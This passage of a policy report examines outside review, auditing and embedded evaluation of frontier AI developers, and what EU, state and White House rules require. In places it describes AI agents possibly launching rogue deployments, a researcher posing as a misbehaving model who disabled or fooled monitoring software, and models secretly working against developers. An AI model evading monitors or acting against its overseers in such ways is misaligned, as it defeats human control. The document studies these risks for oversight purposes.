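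*Reviewing* means checking whether a company's evidence supports its written conclusion. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the section's conclusion poorly supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response (METR, 2026).

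*Auditing* a company means checking its claims against its records, its systems and what its staff say. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) call for audits that use deep, secure access to non-public information and cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

| Work | What it can establish | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
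| Testing a model | Whether the model shows an ability or behaviour under test | The model with and without safeguards, and its raw reasoning | Behaviour that the tests don't provoke, and weaknesses elsewhere in the company |
| Reviewing an argument | Whether the evidence presented supports the conclusion | The full report and answers to questions | Evidence that the company left out |
| Auditing the company | Whether the company's claims match its records and practice | Logs, systems, internal documents and private interviews | Anything outside the agreed scope |

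In the checkpoint example, the company's safeguards blocked only 60% of attempts in a batch of tests whose results never reached the risk team. An outside tester might have found the same weakness by giving the model the same tools. A reviewer could have questioned the assumption that blocking 90% of attempts removes 90% of the help. But to discover that the company already had worse results than it reported, an outsider would have needed the logs or an engineer willing to talk about them.

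### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic let METR review its pilot sabotage report in October 2025, though no rule required it to. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its practices would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic has since written rules for external review. Its current policy requires a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, a power that Anthropic gave the trustees in April 2026. It also requires one if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report leaves out that much. But the company itself determines whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February,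 each time also changing when a review is compulsory.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. The policy also discourages the company from choosing teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers.

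Between them, the reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may criticise the reasoning, the redactions and the company's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These terms are generous for reviewing an argument, but the policy promises reviewers only the report and some answers, not the records behind it. A reviewer of the February report would have had little chance of discovering that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, because the report did not mention the contractor platforms.

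The timing also limits what a review can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before outside reviewers receive it. The reviewers get it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the company may already have acted on the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

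Anthropic has sought more review than the automatic rule requires. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of the August 2026 report, although Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed the threshold.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A Risk Report review starts from the company's own account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead presents METR's own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

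METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

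The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) fell under means, motive and opportunity, similar to the division into capability, propensity and opportunity described earlier. It included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately. METR also drew on a trial in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

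METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to find and stop them.

Because the report assessed companies rather than releases, it could cover models not yet released to customers, and METR could repeat the assessment at regular intervals rather than waiting for a product launch. The companies also had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a month later.

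One weakness METR acknowledges in its pilot is that any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its information. If ten companies joined such an exercise, three had serious problems, and two of those three withdrew, the public would read about one troubled company in eight instead of three in ten. Publishing a list of everyone who joined would remove much of this bias, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

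The companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made small corrections and additions.

The most awkward limit is METR's need for good relations with the companies. METR says this affected its decision to let companies withdraw silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible in a pilot, but comparison is one of the main things an outsider can offer, because a company's own auditors see only that company.

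METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026. It also sets out a broader proposal for the future, under which METR would investigate a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

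### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an outside report need to know how thorough the assessment was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Higher levels justify more confidence because the auditors rely less on trusting the company.

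The levels might look roughly like this for the half-trained model. The details are illustrative.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditors could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model and selected test results | A few weeks | The risk estimate is reasonable if the company supplied the important evidence |
| AAL-2 | Also test logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Several months | The estimate matches the company's records, if those records are genuine |
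| AAL-3 | Standing access to most systems, with the right to run checks at any checkpoint | Several years | Hiding a serious problem would be difficult |
| AAL-4 | Also records and equipment that the company can't secretly alter | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels depend on technology that is not ready yet. Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise.

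A level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company is taking an enormous risk, and a company with a harmless model might have only an AAL-1 audit.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* would work on site for months, follow a model's development and talk to the people building it.

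Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these publicly, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

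Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier would see less but could publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

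OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers assessors access to things like intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Their tasks are quite narrow:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
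- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. A broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

The access OpenAI gives outside assessors falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI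 replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. By the distinction above, OpenAI has arranged some deep testing and some review, but nobody will audit the company as a whole.

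Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to an audit, though it may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. When Anthropic looked for break-ins in the summer, it had 141,006 runs to review, which would take six people more than two years at ten minutes per run.

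Evaluators can have AI read the records for them, but its judgement may be worse than theirs. METR and Redwood researchers used AI this way when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for which they had only six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they admitted that their AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Evaluators could instead read a random sample themselves. But by the rule for clean tests, 300 harmless records would only show that fewer than about 1% of all records are harmful, which is little reassurance when a single run can break into another company.

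### Payment and choice of auditor

An outside assessor can be honest and still depend on the company, most simply for money. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of Accenture's income, but Accenture could still lose a valuable partner over a harsh report.

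Anthropic's own criteria seem consistent with this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators who own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits these criteria better than Accenture does. It takes no payment for its assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

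An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the company it assesses. METR accepts free access to models, and much of its work would be impossible without it. A company that dislikes one report can be less helpful with the next. An assessor also has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in Goodfire's favour.

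Companies also choose who assesses them. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but the power to approve assessors would also let a company turn away a known critic. Anthropic requires the Trust to approve reviewers of its Risk Reports, which is better because the trustees have no financial stake in the outcome.

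Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the voluntary accord developers signed at the White House in September doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound. The IIA applies the same principle to internal auditors.

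### Access to evidence

What financial auditors find depends heavily on where they get their evidence. Deloitte had approved the accounts of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York, in earlier years. During the 2011 audit, its auditors went back to Longtop's banks to check the balances. Bank staff told them that earlier confirmations were false and that Longtop had large loans missing from its records. Longtop's managers then tried to stop the checks and seized some of the auditors' papers. Deloitte resigned and gave its reasons in a letter that became public, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted Longtop a few months later.

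EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about money supposedly held there, and had instead relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. EY eventually refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

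Both firms were large, experienced and paid by the company they audited. Deloitte succeeded only when it went to a source its client did not control, after years of approving the accounts. An AI auditor has no outside party like a bank to ask for a list of dangerous test results. The nearest equivalent is a log that the developers can't edit, or a test that the auditor runs without warning.

That makes conversations with staff especially valuable. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Suppose that 2 of a company's 50 safety staff know about a missing test and the company approves 10 for interview. Even if it picked the 10 at random, there would be only about a 36% chance of including at least one of the two.

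Outside evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever side is right, staff who are unsure what they may tell evaluators are likely to say less.

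### Publication and liability

Outside assessors can inform the public only if they can publish their findings. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models used only inside the company. That restriction would cover the half-trained model in the checkpoint example. Transluce would still send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, so the directors would learn of any danger it found.

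Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict what it can publish. Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

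OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because nobody can exploit that finding. A fixed deadline would stop a company from delaying publication by fixing the problem slowly.

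Assessors also need to face consequences for carelessness. A financial auditor who approves false accounts may face lawsuits, fines or a ban. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of major companies. Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in some detail, and they include no comparable penalty for a mistaken conclusion. An AI evaluator mainly risks its reputation, which is a weak deterrent when a mistake about a rare catastrophe may never come to light.

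Heavy liability for assessors could also do harm. No small non-profit could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and one facing ruin over an honest mistake might refuse the work or fill its report with disclaimers. It would be more practical to hold assessors responsible for what they can control, such as disclosing conflicts, running the tests they claim to have run and reporting everything the company refused to show them.

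### Access and the security of the weights

Thieves can target outside assessors too, and the assessors' tests can go wrong. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported that cybersecurity tests using its models at two outside partners had gone beyond their intended boundaries. The testers had deliberately lowered some safeguards to see what the models could do.

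Whether more access is worth the risk depends on what the auditors do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 0.1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, and that a thorough outside audit would reduce it by a tenth, or 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that the extra access would raise the annual chance of someone stealing the weights by 0.05 percentage points. If 1% of such thefts led to a catastrophe, the access would add 0.0005 percentage points of risk, a twentieth of what the audit removes. The audit would do more harm than good only if more than a fifth of thefts led to a catastrophe.

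The clean rooms suggested for internal auditors would also reduce the added risk from outsiders. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from evaluators, partly because they may also work for its rivals. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These precautions hinder the auditors little. If a company refused to show them test logs or incident records, however, they would have to rely on its word, and the refusal would protect few secrets that a thief could use.

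## What do laws and agreements require?

METR works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A law could make such access mandatory, but as of late 2026 Illinois was the only American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and those audits begin in 2028. None of the rules below requires a developer to estimate the probability of catastrophe as a number.

| Must the developer... | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
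|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate probability? | Yes, but words are enough | No, only assess the risk | No, only assess the risk | No |
| Separate risk assessment from development? | Yes, under the Code's standard arrangement | No | No, but auditors examine internal controls | Not clearly |
| Maintain internal audit? | Yes, or an equivalent, under the standard arrangement | No | No | An internal team checks controls |
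| Admit an outside auditor? | Outside evaluators usually test the model | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes |
| Report to a board or government? | Both | Government | Government | Board |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |

### The European Code and the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not mention risk teams or internal auditors.

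The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use their adherence to the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses the easiest way to prove compliance.

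The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express this estimate as a range of percentages, a matrix or a label such as "moderate". Anthropic's rating of "low" could therefore satisfy the Code.

Commitment 4 covers risk acceptance. A company must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached. It bases these tiers on the model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

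Because that rule covers development, the company can't put off the question about the half-trained model until release. The Code also calls for lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, which a company can define by computing power or stage of development. These trigger points resemble the checkpoints discussed here. But the company writes its own criteria, so the Code doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

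Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have complied if it follows an arrangement very close to the Three Lines Model.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code's standard arrangement | Equivalent in the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Board |
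| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent | Third line |

This is the clearest official support for separating the risk team from development. The third row rules out giving the second-line job to the head of research. But companies may apply the arrangement "as appropriate" to their risks, or comply in a different way. Outside assurance is also called for only "as appropriate", and it covers whether the company's processes and measures are adequate, not whether a particular estimate is right.

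The Code goes further on outside testing, requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, and how the company decided to proceed. For the half-trained model, the report could arrive months after the company decided to continue training.

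The Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the Code does. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### Disclosure in California and New York

The American state laws use a higher computing threshold than the AI Act, and their main duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

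| Law | When it applies | Developers with the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
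| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, for example, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, while a $3 million fine would be 0.015% of revenue. A state fine is unlikely to change that company's decision about a valuable model, though the publicity might.

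California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

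Accounts of the New York law's thresholds differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures match the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which the state later amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended act follows the same template as California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also lists the same thresholds for both states, so I have used those in the table.

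Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework covers how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, governs the process and uses outsiders to assess risk, but the company designs all of this itself. Latham & Watkins describes the part about outsiders as a policy commitment that the company writes in its own words, not a requirement to have an audit.

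This gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises to keep its risk team separate from research can be penalized for breaking that promise, so it is legally safer not to make it. Publication may counteract this incentive if customers and employees notice what a framework leaves out.

The laws also require less of companies during training than during use. Companies must describe in the framework how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or make extensive internal use of it, but no similar requirement applies to a decision to train for another month. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), California, New York and Illinois all require developers to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

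A summary of this kind could include the risk team's estimate, but no law requires a numerical estimate, so the state may be unable to add up the industry's total risk.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Campaigners had also wanted compulsory audits in California and New York, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). The idea had support from both parties in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the governor signed the bill in July 2026.

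A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

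Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say the auditor checks compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the Act's wording, which limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation. On this narrower reading, an auditor need not check whether the company reported incidents on time.

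The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. Latham & Watkins expect this assessment to cover matters such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor could therefore criticise a risk team that depends on the head of research, although the Act doesn't require a separate team.

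In the checkpoint example, the safeguards team had left out 250 unfavourable test results. If the company had promised in its framework that the risk team would use every relevant result, the omission would be a deviation that the Illinois auditor should report. If it had made no such promise, the auditor could still describe the gap as a weak control, but the company might have complied with the law. An auditor checking compliance might also miss a false assumption in the risk team's method.

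It is unclear whether enough people can do this work. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do it. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first because people who know both auditing and AI safety are scarce. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, which leaves about 18 months from signing to train auditors and agree on methods.

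Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see it. Officials may therefore have to rely on a report the developer has redacted when deciding whether to investigate that developer.

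### Who approves the auditors?

Illinois sets conditions for auditors but does not license them. California has considered two bills to fill that gap. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies that set safety standards and certify AI developers against them. Participation would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

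Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California has since signed new laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. It doesn't name the laws, but the description fits these two proposals. Validating auditors does not in itself require any developer to have an audit, so California may have approved auditors whom frontier developers don't have to hire. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but nobody has approved those auditors. If Illinois accepted California's list, developers could meet its requirement by hiring approved auditors.

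The legal protection in the original SB 813, its most debatable feature, would have given companies a reason to volunteer for scrutiny but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If several private bodies competed for customers, each would have had an incentive to make certification easy, and the state would have needed to withdraw approval from the worst of them.

DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of such a system. The Illinois law lets a developer follow federal rules instead, but only if they are at least equivalent and include independent audits. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard also breaks the Illinois law.

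### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has four layers:

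1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
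4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. National Law Review also notes that the accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, specify a testing method or require auditors' reports to be published. It names no audit standard, so two companies could both claim a successful audit after very different amounts of work.

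The second layer is ambiguous because a team that checks the controls and ensures repairs could be a risk team, an internal audit function or a mixture of the two. The accord would have been clearer if it had specified whom this team reports to and who can dismiss its head. The fourth layer helps somewhat, because it gives internal auditors access to independent directors.

None of the layers requires an estimate of risk. Controls can work as intended and still leave too much danger, for example if the company intended to block only 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon. A board committee that receives four reassuring reports about controls still needs someone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

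On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

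Hiring the auditor a month before the standards are due is a little odd, since an auditor needs criteria to audit against. It could work if the auditor spends January learning how the company operates.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. That may expose them to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought such suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government standard would carry less of this risk. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of them.

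### How audit and government supervision affect each other

A private auditor who works inside an AI company can follow a model's development, learn which records are reliable and notice when a safeguard stops working. Government inspectors usually arrive later and know less about the company. But an auditor's access generally depends on a contract, and the auditor can only recommend fixes. A regulator with the Commission's powers can demand test results, fine the company and order it to withdraw the model.

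Auditors and regulators can make each other more effective. The auditor tells the regulator where to look, and the company has more reason to cooperate with the auditor when refusing may lead to an official investigation. A regulator that sees reports from every developer can also notice faults that several developers share.

This works only if the information reaches the regulator. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. As in Illinois, the platforms can remove sensitive material from the audit reports they publish, but they must give regulators the complete versions. Illinois could adopt the same rule without revealing any secrets to the public. It could also let auditors report an urgent danger directly to the state. The Illinois Act currently protects a developer's employees who manage critical safety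 risks if they speak up. That should include the risk team, but it is not clear that an outside auditor qualifies.

A weak audit can leave the public worse protected than no audit, because officials may relax when a company passes. Suppose 100 companies each have one serious weakness. Government inspectors find it in half of the companies they visit, weak auditors find it in 20 companies, and strong auditors find it in 80.

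| Arrangement (illustrative) | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| No audits, and inspectors visit every company | 50 |
| Weak audits, and inspectors skip companies that passed | 20 |
| Weak audits, and inspectors visit companies that passed | 60 |
| Strong audits, and inspectors skip companies that passed | 80 |
| Strong audits, and inspectors visit companies that passed | 90 |

Adding weak audits reduces the number of weaknesses found from 50 to 20 if inspectors trust the results, but raises it to 60 if they keep inspecting. The figures assume that inspectors and auditors make independent mistakes. If inspectors only read the auditors' files, they will miss many of the same weaknesses.

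The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing's design and secrecy, but also found that the agency had delegated too much of the work without enough supervision. Outside auditors should be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but regulators without their own technical staff would have just as much trouble judging the quality of the checks.

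The regulator can remedy this by testing the auditors. It could repeat part of an audit at random, or plant mistakes in a practice estimate, as a board can do with its internal auditors. The United States partly does this in accounting. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board that inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from the work. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could check a large share of their audits each year, if it could recruit people who understand both the models and how to calculate risk.
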